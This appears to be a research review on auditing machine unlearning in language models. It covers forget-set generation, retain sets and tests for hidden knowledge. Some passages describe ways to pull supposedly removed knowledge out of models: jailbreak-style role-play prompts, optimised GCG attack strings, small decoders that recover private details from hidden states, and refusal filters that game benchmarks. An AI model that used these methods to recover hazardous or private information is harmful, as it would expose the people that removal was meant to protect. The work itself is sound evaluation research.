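Hiding one fact can require removing many others. Ron and Ginny Weasley are linked through two parents and five other brothers, which makes seven separate paths, so a developer must remove at least seven facts to hide that they are siblings. If all seven are facts about Ginny, the model loses her whole immediate family. The shared surname would still be a strong hint that she and Ron are related.

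### Exact unlearning can fail these audits

Suppose the forget set is a chapter that says Ginny is Ron's sister, and the retain set has other chapters that name their parents. A model retrained without the first chapter would still learn who the parents are. A judge could infer from its answers that Ginny and Ron are siblings, and the audit would count the fact as not forgotten. Exact unlearning is defined by this retrained model, so the audit is stricter than exact unlearning. An unlearned model could pass only by losing facts that the developer is allowed to keep.

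All five audits compare the unlearned model with the original model or with a score of zero. Neither comparison allows for a model that can still infer the answer from the retain data. Shah and colleagues define removal as making the model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set, but they also expect the unlearned model to fail the questions. These two requirements conflict whenever the retain data supports the answer.

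Shah and colleagues defend the stricter test by arguing that people often ask indirect questions, and that users and regulators care about "outcome-level guarantees, not phrasing-specific ones". This argument is convincing for aliases, paraphrases and most multi-hop questions, because a model that names Stephen King in reply to a longer question has revealed what the developer tried to remove. But the argument does not explain why a model should lose facts that come from permitted sources.

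Wei and colleagues argue that people will lose trust in unlearning if someone can reconstruct a removed fact. Wang and colleagues try to limit the downsides of preventing this. Both assume that the removed fact should be impossible to infer, but whether it should be depends on why the developer is removing it.

Where a retrained reference exists, the auditor can correct the score. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the judge's rating of the target given the facts that the reference model confirms, the corrected score is

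$$\frac{f_{\text{pre}} - f_{\text{unl}}}{f_{\text{pre}} - f_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Suppose the rating is 5 before unlearning, 4 afterwards and 4 for the reference. The original formula gives 0.2, which looks like failure, while the corrected one gives 1, because the unlearned model reveals no more than the reference. If the reference also gets 5, the corrected formula divides by zero. The auditor should leave out such a target because it cannot test the removal of documents.

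When the aim is to remove documents, a multi-hop question is fair if at least one link in its chain of facts appears only in the forget corpus and the retain corpus gives no other way to reach the answer. MUSE already has a suitable reference model, and LUCID's graphs could supply the chains.

### Where the stricter standard fits

When a publisher withdraws its articles, a model retrained without them is the right standard for inferred facts, as it is for shared facts. The multi-hop, reverse and alias questions are still useful if the auditor compares the unlearned model's results with those of the retrained model.

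Privacy is the strongest argument for the stricter standard. Suppose a hospital wants a model to forget a patient's HIV diagnosis. The model no longer gives the diagnosis, but it still confirms that the patient attends a certain clinic and that the clinic treats only HIV. The patient is no better off than before, even though both facts came from permitted sources.

The developer should then remove the link between the patient and the clinic, since the clinic's speciality is public and useful to others. A minimum cut weighted by the model's confidence would remove the speciality instead if the confidence were 0.9 for the patient's link to the clinic and 0.7 for the speciality, because it removes the fact with the lower weight. For privacy requests, a fact's weight should depend on whether the model may keep it, not on the model's confidence in it.

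Hazardous knowledge also calls for the stricter standard, but only up to a point. A model that no longer gives a method for making a pathogen is still dangerous if it gives each step in answer to separate questions. But an expert might derive parts of the method from textbook biology, and removing all of that would make the model useless to students and doctors, so the developer has to decide in advance which supporting facts are dangerous enough to remove.

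Whether a fact counts as forgotten also depends on who is making the inference. Wei and colleagues limit their chains to three facts and acknowledge that a real attacker may reason better than their judge, o4-mini. A pass means that o4-mini could not infer the target from the chains the search found, and the same model could fail with a stronger judge. An auditor using this standard should report the judge and the maximum chain length, and repeat the test when better judges become available.

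## Can forget and retain sets be generated without a ready corpus?

Many unlearning requests name a person or topic but include no documents. The developer then has to create the forget set, and may leave out facts the model has learned or include facts it hasn't. *Confess What You Know* calls both errors "forget-set misalignment" and measures their effects in a controlled experiment.

The researchers chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors as targets. They trained Llama-2-7B on ten questions about each target and on every question about the other 180 authors, then unlearned with gradient ascent. One forget set had five of the ten learned facts about each target, and the other had the same five plus five facts the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer.

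| | Before unlearning | Forget set of learned facts only | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned facts missing from the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about the other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

With the smaller forget set, the model forgot the facts left out of it only slightly more than facts about unrelated authors. Forgetting one fact about a person therefore did not spread to other facts about the same person, beyond the general damage to the model. Including facts the model had never learned added almost no forgetting but a lot of damage, although the damage was smaller when measured by ROUGE recall, which fell only from 0.640 to 0.609 on the other authors.

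A good forget set contains most of what the model knows about the unlearning target (high recall) and consists mostly of things the model knows (high precision). Developers can have the model itself or an outside model write the text, or they can question the model and store its answers as separate facts.

### Textbooks from an outside model

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, start from nothing but the name of a topic, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes a kind of textbook:

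1. It lists 10 subfields of the topic.
2. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, which makes 800.
3. It writes five short chapters about each bullet point, which makes 4,000.

A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

Zhu and colleagues tested the result on two models with three unlearning methods, including RMU. Their "unlearning utility" is the average of the percentage fall in score on topic questions and the percentage change in score on general tests. A model that loses 60% of its score on the topic and 4% on the general tests gets (60 − 4) / 2 = 28. The table shows the mean utility over the six combinations of model and method.

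| | Generated textbook | Expert-collected papers and documents, or the novels | Simple lists of key facts from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 17.8 | 22.5 | 8.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 17.3 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| Harry Potter | 28.1 | 15.9 | – |

In biosecurity, the expert-collected papers did better than the textbook in five of the six combinations. In cybersecurity, the expert-collected documents did better in four, and their average is lower only because one combination scored 2.0. The textbook can therefore substitute for expert-collected text on these topics, though it works less well in biosecurity.

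On Harry Potter, the textbook worked better as a forget set than the novels in all six combinations. This may be partly because novels are mostly ordinary narrative English, so disrupting a model on that text also disrupts it elsewhere. With RMU on Llama 3, unlearning with the novels lowered the score on a mathematics test from 75.3% to 20.6%, while unlearning with the textbook lowered it only to 73.3%.

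Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the textbook's success to its variety. When they removed the intermediate steps, the sentences became more alike for all three topics. Utility fell for biosecurity and Harry Potter but hardly changed for cybersecurity, so variety does not always help.

An outside model can write accurately only about subjects covered in its training data. GPT-4o-mini can produce a textbook on biosecurity, but it would have to fabricate facts about a private person whose records appear only in the target model's training data.

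### Text from the target model

Alternatively, the target model can generate its own forget set. Zhu and colleagues tried this with their textbook procedure and one unlearning method. Mistral did at least as well with its own text as with GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity text.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, built a system called BiForget around this idea. For a whole topic, it works as follows:

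1. The target model lists subjects within the topic, such as characters or concepts.
2. It answers several kinds of prompt about each subject, and a filter removes answers that are off topic.
3. The program stops asking when further answers no longer change the variety of the collection.
4. Role-play prompts, of the kind people use to get past a model's refusals, produce up to 1,000 further texts.
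5. The model writes question-and-answer pairs, and the program keeps those in which even the least expected words have a fairly high probability, a possible sign of memorisation.

If the request lists particular statements instead of a topic, the target model paraphrases each one.

The stopping rule in step 3 uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If $h_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, the variety of $n$ texts is their average pairwise distance:

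$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)\right).$$

BiForget stops when a new batch changes this average by less than 0.001. But an average stabilizes as the sample grows, whether or not the sample is complete. A model that kept writing about the same ten characters would also reach a stable average, so the rule shows that the model has stopped producing different kinds of text, but not that the text covers all of the model's knowledge.

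On the Harry Potter task from MUSE, BiForget needed half as much text as the novels. With gradient ascent and KLR, the model trained on BiForget's text scored 20.7 on the retain questions, compared with 12.0 for the novels and 9.2 for Zhu and colleagues' textbook. The retrained reference scored 74.5, so all three models had lost most of what they should have kept. Their forget scores, in the same order, were 14.8, 10.1 and 15.3. These are all well below the reference's 28.9, so the novels' lower score is not a better result.

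With all three methods tested on WMDP, BiForget outperformed the expert-collected biology papers but did worse than the expert-collected cybersecurity documents. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the target model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity. Before unlearning, it answered 47% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 71% in biology. The comparison is also sensitive to the experimental setup. RMU with the biosecurity textbook left Llama 3 with 49% accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but 33% in Xu and colleagues' rerun, and this gap is larger than many of the gaps between forget sets.

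Xu and colleagues' own measure of relevance is less convincing than these results. It compares the embeddings of the texts with that of the topic's name. BiForget's text scores much closer to "Harry Potter" (0.84) than the novels do (0.58), even though the novels are the material to remove. Text therefore seems to score higher when it talks about the topic by name.

They also argue mathematically that the target model is the best source. If $p_f$ is the true distribution of the forget data and $q$ is the distribution of generated text, the error in the unlearning update is at most $L\,W_1(q, p_f)$, where $W_1$ measures the distance between them and $L$ is a constant. They assume that the target model's text is closer to $p_f$ than an outside model's text, and conclude that its error is smaller. Even if the assumption is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a smaller upper bound doesn't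 guarantee a smaller error. For example, a source with an upper bound of 5 could have an error of 4, while a source with an upper bound of 8 has an error of 2.

### Building a graph from the model's answers

Free text doesn't give the developer a list of the facts in the forget set. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGE, which first organises the target model's answers into a graph. The user supplies only a name or a short description, which Li and colleagues argue is safer than accepting documents, because documents might leak private information, include other people's data or contain text designed to damage the model.

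MAGE asks the target model about the person several times and extracts the names and events from each answer. The strength of an item $v$ is the share of answers that mention it. If nine out of ten answers about Taylor Swift mention "Blank Space", its strength is 0.9. MAGE keeps the items above a threshold and then asks about Swift again in connection with each of them. An arrow from item $u$ to item $v$ has the weight

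$$w(u,v) = \frac{c(u,v)}{\sum_{v'} c(u,v')},$$

where $c(u,v)$ counts how often $v$ comes up in answers about $u$.

To choose facts for the forget set, the program takes random walks through the graph from the target. The chance of moving from $u$ to $v$ is proportional to

$$w(u,v)\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{vis}(v)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\text{vis}(v)$ is the number of earlier visits to $v$ and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the program avoids repetition. Suppose three songs have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 1. After three visits to the strongest song, its value falls to 0.15, and the song with weight 0.3 becomes the most likely next step.

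For each pair of neighbouring items on a walk, the target model writes a statement connecting them and a question whose answer is the unlearning target, such as "Which artist released 'Blank Space' in 2014?" Walks that don't include the unlearning target produce questions about other people, which the developer uses to preserve related knowledge.

On RWKU, Li and colleagues compared MAGE with three other ways of generating the forget set. MAGE removed the most knowledge with GA, NPO and GA+GDR, but RWKU's own forget set removed slightly more with GA+KLR. MAGE protected nearby knowledge poorly where it removed the most. With NPO, the average score fell from 0.68 to 0.33 on the forget questions and from 0.69 to 0.40 on the neighbour questions. The score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 0.41 to 0.17. RWKU's own forget set kept the neighbour score at 0.65, but the forget score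 was still 0.64.

MAGE does not check whether the model's answers are true. Repetition filters out one-off inventions, but a model can repeat the same false claim in every answer.

### Eliciting and checking separate facts

CONFS, the system in *Confess What You Know*, also starts from a name but produces a list of individual facts:

1. A program asks the target model five times to list everything it remembers about the person.
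2. GPT-4o turns each claim into triples with the person as the head entity, and splits triples that contain several facts. A claim about a degree in economics from the University of Pennsylvania can become separate facts about the university, the degree and the subject.
3. If the tail of a triple has details of its own, the program asks for one. After the model names a book, for example, the program may ask for its year of publication. The model can reply "UNKNOWN", which ends that line of questions.
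4. GPT-4o writes one question for each simple fact, and two for each fact with an added detail.
5. The target model answers each question five times, and an entailment model estimates how likely each answer is to contradict the original one. CONFS keeps the fact if the average is below 0.7.

This threshold is fairly lenient. If three of the five answers clearly contradict the original and two clearly don't, the average is about 0.6 and the fact stays in.

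The check measures consistency, so a false claim can also pass. The researchers defend this because the model would still tell a user the false claim. That is reasonable if the goal is to stop a model from spreading a rumour, but it means the list is not a record of the training data.

The researchers measured the quality of the lists by comparing them with the 400 original question-and-answer pairs about the 20 authors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

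| Forget set | Questions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recall of questions and answers | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.123 |
| RWKU's method of generating text | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.195 |
| CONFS, steps 1, 2 and 4 only | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| CONFS without the final check | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.283 |
| Full CONFS | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.402 |

The full version recovered about 151 of the 400 original facts, and about 129 of its 300 questions matched one of them. Most of the gain in precision came from the final check, which removed about 414 unmatched questions and only 43 matched ones.

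Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, lowered F1 only to 0.382. This matters for privacy because a developer who uses GPT-4o sends the person's details to another company.

A recall of 0.378 is low, but the researchers consider it a conservative estimate because the matching rule is strict. For example, one original answer gives an author's full name and his birthplace, Dhaka in Bangladesh. CONFS had "Dhaka" and "Bangladesh" as answers to separate questions, which did not count as a match. More than half of the missed pairs had at least one such fragment in the CONFS list, so fewer than a third of the 400 pairs had neither a match nor a fragment. Some fragments are only loosely related to the original pair. The question about Dhaka asks where the author "is located", not where he was born.

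The unlearning results are surprisingly good for such an incomplete list. The table gives ROUGE recall after unlearning, which was about 0.98 on both sets beforehand.

| Forget set | GA, forget | GA, retain | NPO, forget | NPO, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 400 pairs | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| RWKU's method | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Full CONFS | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

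Both methods caused more forgetting and less damage with CONFS than with the complete original data. This is hard to reconcile with the controlled experiment, where forgetting did not spread to facts missing from the forget set. Either CONFS contains many more of the facts than the strict rule matches, or its short questions about single facts affect other knowledge of the same author. Scoring the 249 unmatched facts separately would help show which explanation is right.

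The advantage was much smaller for real people. For the first ten people in RWKU, the score on ordinary questions after gradient ascent was 0.060 using CONFS and 0.065 using RWKU's own forget set.

### Why facts the model never learned do harm

It might seem harmless to make a model forget something it doesn't know. To explain why it isn't, the researchers approximate how one step of gradient ascent changes the loss on retained facts. If $n_K$ of the $n$ facts in the forget set are known to the model and $n_U$ are unknown, the change is about

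$$\eta\left(\frac{n_K}{n}\, g_K \cdot g_{\text{ret}} + \frac{n_U}{n}\, g_U \cdot g_{\text{ret}}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and each $g$ is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the loss on that group of facts. The product of two gradients is large when an update that raises one group's loss also raises the other's. In the experiment, the product was much larger for unknown facts than for known ones. The researchers' explanation is that an unknown fact has no specific memory to erase, so the update changes parameters that many other answers depend on.

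Gradient ascent also pushes harder on tokens the model doesn't know. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score has size $1 - p$. This is 0.01 for a memorised token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.95 for an unknown one with a probability of 0.05, so the unknown token gets a push 95 times as strong at the start of unlearning. NPO doesn't remove this problem, because it starts with the same push as gradient ascent on every answer, known or unknown.

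The generated forget sets show the same pattern. The loss on retained facts was 0.45 before unlearning. It rose by 0.11 with CONFS, where 54% of the facts were outside the original data, by 0.31 with RWKU's method (68%), and by 3.53 with simple recall (91%). The three forget sets also differ in length and style, so these results cannot prove that precision caused the difference, but they are consistent with the controlled experiment.

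### Drawing the boundary with retained knowledge

A generated forget set also needs a retain set, because unlearning should remove a limited number of facts and preserve everything else the model has learned. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* argues that a forget set should therefore have many different questions about a few facts, and a retain set should cover many different kinds of facts.

SUITE, the paper's dataset, covers four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to extract 25 separate facts, then checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact has a direct question, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and a reverse question, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. The audit adds an indirect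 question that refers to the January 1986 disaster instead of naming the shuttle.

Every question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro the test variants, so that a method couldn't succeed by learning one model's style. The strictest score counts a fact as forgotten only if no test variant reveals it.

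With three questions per fact, a model has 45 chances to reveal each fact, so the audit is sensitive to scoring errors. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of answers as revealing the fact, and the errors were independent, about 36% of the forgotten facts would appear to be remembered.

The retain set has four categories:

- **Related facts**, in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness to the topic. The closest tier includes the year of the Challenger's first flight. Five distant tiers appear only in the audit.
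- **Questions of the same form**, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
- **Questions with the same words**, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, a trench in the Pacific.
- **General knowledge**, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

To see what a narrower test would miss, the researchers imitated LKF, the dataset of obscure historical facts from *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their version uses only the direct forget questions and related retain facts from SUITE's Challenger disaster questions. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model on this narrower data with six methods, then ran both audits. The table shows five of the methods. JensUn comes from the same paper as LKF, and JensUn++ is the researchers' improvement on it, which trains the model to give a clear refusal.

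| Method | Facts still revealed, LKF-style audit | Facts still revealed, SUITE audit | Correct answers in the closest retain tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| GA with GDR | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% |

NPO left four of the 25 facts in the model according to the narrower audit, but 24 according to SUITE's. Reverse questions exposed most of NPO's failures, while indirect questions alone exposed most of RMU's. The narrower audit overstated forgetting much less for the other three methods. These figures come from one topic and an imitation of LKF, so they don't show how wrong the published results on the original dataset were.

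The last column shows damage that a general knowledge test would mostly miss. Four of the five methods eliminated every correct answer in the closest tier, but only GA with GDR lowered the general knowledge score by more than two points. RMU also failed on every question containing the capitalised word "Challenger", whatever the subject, but not on questions containing "challenger" in lower case.

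Training on SUITE's broader data reduced the share of revealed facts from 96% to 12% for NPO and from 12% to zero for JensUn, but RMU stayed at 100%. Some of this improvement is expected because SUITE's training data includes reverse questions about the same facts. The indirect questions are a fairer test of whether forgetting extends to new kinds of question. NPO's score on direct and indirect questions together fell from 28% to 12%.

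SUITE can find only the kinds of damage its four categories cover. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) instead searches for harmless knowledge that unlearning has destroyed and standard tests miss, so it can reveal losses that nobody thought to test for. But because the search targets failures, its failure rate doesn't estimate how much the model has lost overall. An auditor still needs a random sample of facts the model should have retained to estimate that.

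### Keeping the audit separate from the unlearning data

CONFS or MAGE could supply audit questions as well as a forget set. That would save work, but mistakes in the forget set would then also appear in the audit.

Suppose a model knows 400 facts about a group of people, and a program elicits 151 of them, as CONFS did by the strict count. The developer then removes only those 151. An audit based on the same list would show that the model reveals 0% of the facts, while one based on an independent list of all 400 would show that it still reveals 62%. The program never elicited the other 249, but a user could still get them by asking directly.

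False answers cause a different error. If the target model consistently gives the wrong birthplace for someone, that birthplace becomes the reference answer. After unlearning, the model might give the true birthplace, and the auditor would score this as successful forgetting.

Using the unlearned model to generate the questions would be worse still. A model trained to output little about a person would produce a short list of questions, so the audit would be short too. The lists would also differ between models, as they did with RWKU's filter, making the models' scores hard to compare.

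The boundary between forget and retain facts has the same weakness. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* objects to benchmarks that take this boundary from a graph built by a model, because facts can end up in the wrong set. *The Unlearning Mirage* builds its graph from the target model's answers, so the objection applies to it. DUSK avoids the problem by fixing which facts overlap before the documents are written.

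The experiments with BiForget, MAGE and CONFS avoid the most serious circularity because they measure forgetting with questions from existing benchmarks. A developer handling a real request has no such benchmark and needs another independent source of questions. For a topic such as biosecurity, specialists can write the questions without seeing the generated forget set. For a private person, the developer could generate the forget set from the name alone, while the person gives the auditor a confidential list of facts to test. The auditor would have to protect that list, but the developer could not train on it.

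Even when the forget set and the audit come from separate sources, they don't always need different facts. If a court orders the removal of 25 specific facts, both must include all 25, and only the wording should differ. If the request names a whole topic, the audit should also include facts that the developer's generator never produced.

Before unlearning, the auditor can put the independent questions to the original model and record which ones it answers correctly. Facts it gets wrong then can't show that unlearning worked, but the auditor should keep them in a separate group and test them again afterwards, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

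## Can a model pass the audit and still hold the knowledge?

A model can pass an audit and still hold the facts it was meant to forget if the auditor's questions don't elicit them. The opposite error occurs when an auditor searches harder, with optimised prompts or further training, and introduces facts that are then counted as having survived unlearning. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely, because almost anything that helps a model recall a fact can also help it learn or guess one.

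### Good scores without unlearning

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, got nearly perfect results on TOFU's questions without changing the model. TOFU's question-and-answer pairs almost always include the author's full name, so they used a filter that replaces the answer with a refusal if the question or answer contains a name on the forget list. The filter caught every forget question in the 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% of those in the 10% split, and it blocked no answers about retained authors. The one pair it missed gave only a surname.

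The model behind the filter still holds every fact, and anyone with a copy of its parameters could run it without the filter. Thaker and colleagues accept that filters can be useful in practice, but they object that counting refusals and correct answers doesn't distinguish a filtered model from an unlearned one. TOFU's forget quality can't distinguish them either, because the filter makes the Truth Ratio impossible to calculate.

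Developers can also overfit a method to a benchmark by accident. The unlearning method ECO trains a classifier to recognise forget questions, then corrupts the model's input when it detects one. In the first version of that work, the developers trained the WMDP classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget corpora. The test software begins every question with a sentence that names its subject, and the retain subjects often included the word "college", as in "college biology". The classifier used this clue to separate forget questions from retain questions perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the sentence, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance.

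Fresh questions in the same format may not expose this kind of fitting. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on half the questions and tested it on the other half. It lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.7%, close to RMU's 31.2%, but had little effect on the cybersecurity score. A classifier trained on the forget corpora did no better than chance. They therefore recommend that benchmarks include held-out questions in formats that developers have not seen.

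Mixed queries, like those in BLUR, can also reveal knowledge that a model still holds. When Thaker and colleagues joined a question about a forgotten TOFU author to one about a retained author, the model with ECO answered both correctly.

Much of the field relies on the kind of test they criticise. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

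### Testing text derived from the forget set

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested whether unlearning extends beyond the exact text in the forget set. They built surrogate texts, which are new sentences that a model can partly learn from the forget set but that look different to it:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone.
2. The original model writes a continuation of each forget sentence.
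3. A program repeatedly rephrases the continuation. It favours words that the fine-tuned copy finds more probable, and moves the sentence's embedding away from those of the forget sentences.
4. The program keeps the result only if fine-tuning made it clearly more probable, it is far from its 100 nearest forget sentences, and it is fluent.

They treated the increase in probability in step 4 as evidence that a surrogate carries information learned from the forget set. They kept 100 surrogates for each comparison.

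Jia and colleagues used three models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr) and three forget sets: a recent fantasy novel, toxic online comments and WMDP's biology corpus. They unlearned each set from each model once with NPO and once with RMU, which produced 18 unlearned models. They then calculated seven scores on the forget sentences and on the surrogates. All seven measure how readily the model predicts or reproduces a text, and none involves answering questions.

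The table counts a difference as large if the average scores are more than half a standard deviation apart.

| Forget set | Surrogates look less forgotten | Surrogates look more forgotten | No large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| WMDP biology | 15 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 9 | 49 |

The scores differed by a large amount in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%). In 68 of these (54% of all comparisons), the surrogates seemed less forgotten than the original text. In the other nine they seemed more forgotten, and eight of those came from a single score, which divides a sentence's likelihood by a measure of how compressible it is.

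The program is designed to select sentences far from the forget set, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often audits miss knowledge. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the distance requirement on Llama 3, the differences shrank, and some nearly disappeared. Jia and colleagues describe the surrogates as counterexamples, not a representative sample.

The experiment also lacks a retrained reference model. A language model wrote the surrogates as fluent sentences, so a model not trained on the novel might also assign them fairly high probability, especially after training on other fantasy novels. Jia and colleagues consider retraining too expensive for large models. But they had added the novel and the comments by fine-tuning, so they could have built a reference for those two sets by repeating the fine-tuning without them.

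In a preliminary test, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a model on fan fiction based on a novel, then unlearned the novel but left the fan fiction out of the forget set. Much of the fan fiction still scored as familiar on a membership inference test, particularly the sentences least like the novel. A model retrained without the novel would also have been trained on the fan fiction, so the score may have been right for a request to remove only the novel.

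### When the audit supplies the knowledge

Some auditors train an unlearned model a little further to see whether the lost knowledge returns. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Further training on just five retain examples brought it back to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly teach the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the model.

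Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have known anything about the invented authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in TOFU that let a model infer facts about one author from facts about others. The model may also have become better at multiple-choice questions. Either way, an auditor who saw the same gain in an unlearned model could have mistaken it for returning knowledge.

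A prompt can add information as well. In an attack called Enhanced GCG, a program searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer forget questions when it precedes them. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits of information, so correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions amount to

$$1300 \times 0.55 \times 2 = 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 15 bits and the string about 1,500. In principle, the string could hold all the answers.

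The string has room for the answers but may not contain them, because the search used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to most of the answers. To show that a string can still inject answers, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama 3.2 model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers. They optimised a string on that copy with seven questions, then gave the string to the original model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

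They conclude that the string carried knowledge from one model to the other. But it might instead have made the original model better at answering multiple-choice questions on any subject. Testing the string on unrelated multiple-choice questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result also depended on the form of the answer. With an Enhanced GCG string, a model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they judged the answer it wrote out. Another test measured knowledge by searching for the shortest prompt that produces the right answer. NPO seemed to reduce the model's knowledge when the answer was a letter, but often seemed to increase it when the answer was written text.

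Feng and colleagues propose two principles in response:

- **Minimal information injection:** an audit should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest setting a limit in advance and reporting it, for example in bits.
- **Downstream task awareness:** an audit should test the model in the ways people will use it, including open-ended questions, and report the results for each format.

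### A control that never knew the fact

Limiting the amount of added information reduces the problem, but it doesn't show how much of a gain came from the audit itself. For that, the auditor needs a control model that never learned the facts, usually the retrained reference. The auditor applies the same procedure to both models, with the same amount of effort, and compares the gains:

$$\text{recovery} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}),$$

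where $U$ is the unlearned model's score and $C$ is the control's.

Suppose further training raises the unlearned model from 30% to 60% and the control from 30% to 50%. The control had nothing to recover, so its 20-point gain was new learning. Only the unlearned model's extra 10 points are evidence that it still held the knowledge. If the control had also reached 60%, there would be no such evidence. The relearning test that Dorna and colleagues used to compare scores relies on the same idea.

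The comparison works best when both models start with similar scores and differ only in whether they were trained on the forget set. If the auditor optimises a prompt, they should run the search separately on each model, because a prompt tuned to the unlearned model might do nothing for the control even if a similar search on the control could find one that teaches it just as much.

WMDP has no suitable control because the models learned its facts during their original training. Similar questions about discoveries made after that training ended could serve as a partial substitute. If the procedure raises the score on those questions too, at least part of the gain comes from the audit itself.

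### What studies in 2026 found beyond ordinary answers

In August, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reported a recovery test that did include a control. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained two models to memorise these details, used five methods to unlearn some of them, and then examined the probabilities inside the models instead of relying on ordinary answers.

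After gradient ascent with a KL retain term, one model's ordinary answers contained no postcodes, but Hu and colleagues recovered nearly 97% of the forgotten postcode information. Their score counts matching characters rather than whole postcodes, and they tested only five people. By their measure, a model trained to refuse appeared to have forgotten 82% of the information about years of birth, but only 3% when they looked past the refusals. NPO resisted recovery better than the other methods but still left traces.

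The same procedure recovered almost nothing from a model retrained without the forgotten details. Its scores didn't change for postcodes and insurance numbers and changed only slightly for the other two. So the unlearned models had very likely kept the information rather than learned it from the audit.

The auditor had considerable help, including access to the model's internals and knowledge of each missing detail's format. Someone using a chat service would not have that access, but someone who downloads an open model would.

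Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues proved in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it* (September 2026) that a model's last step can ignore information still present in its hidden states (its layers' activations). The proof shows that hidden knowledge is possible, but not how common it is. They then trained small decoders to turn the hidden states into answers. On TOFU, MUSE News and WMDP biology, these decoders generally recovered more forgotten information than the models' own answers revealed.

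In one example, the question was what year the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model unlearned with NPO answered "2004", while the decoder gave the correct year, 2005.

This is weaker evidence than the postcode result. The researchers trained each decoder on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20%. If they split TOFU's questions at random, a decoder would have trained on roughly 16 questions about each author before answering the remaining four. It could have picked up patterns like those that helped Phi-1.5. The main results don't include a model that never saw the forget set, so they don't show how well the decoders could do from such patterns alone.

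Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose PARS, an unlearning method that trains a model to resist these decoders. In their results table, PARS lowers the entailment score on TOFU from 26.7 to 13.0, compared with 18.6 for NPO. This falls short of the perfect forgetting they claim by the same score in their introduction.

An audit can also find a difference without access to a model's internals, by testing in another language. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tested Llama 3 on TOFU's facts in five languages. After unlearning in English, the model passed TOFU's forget-quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages.

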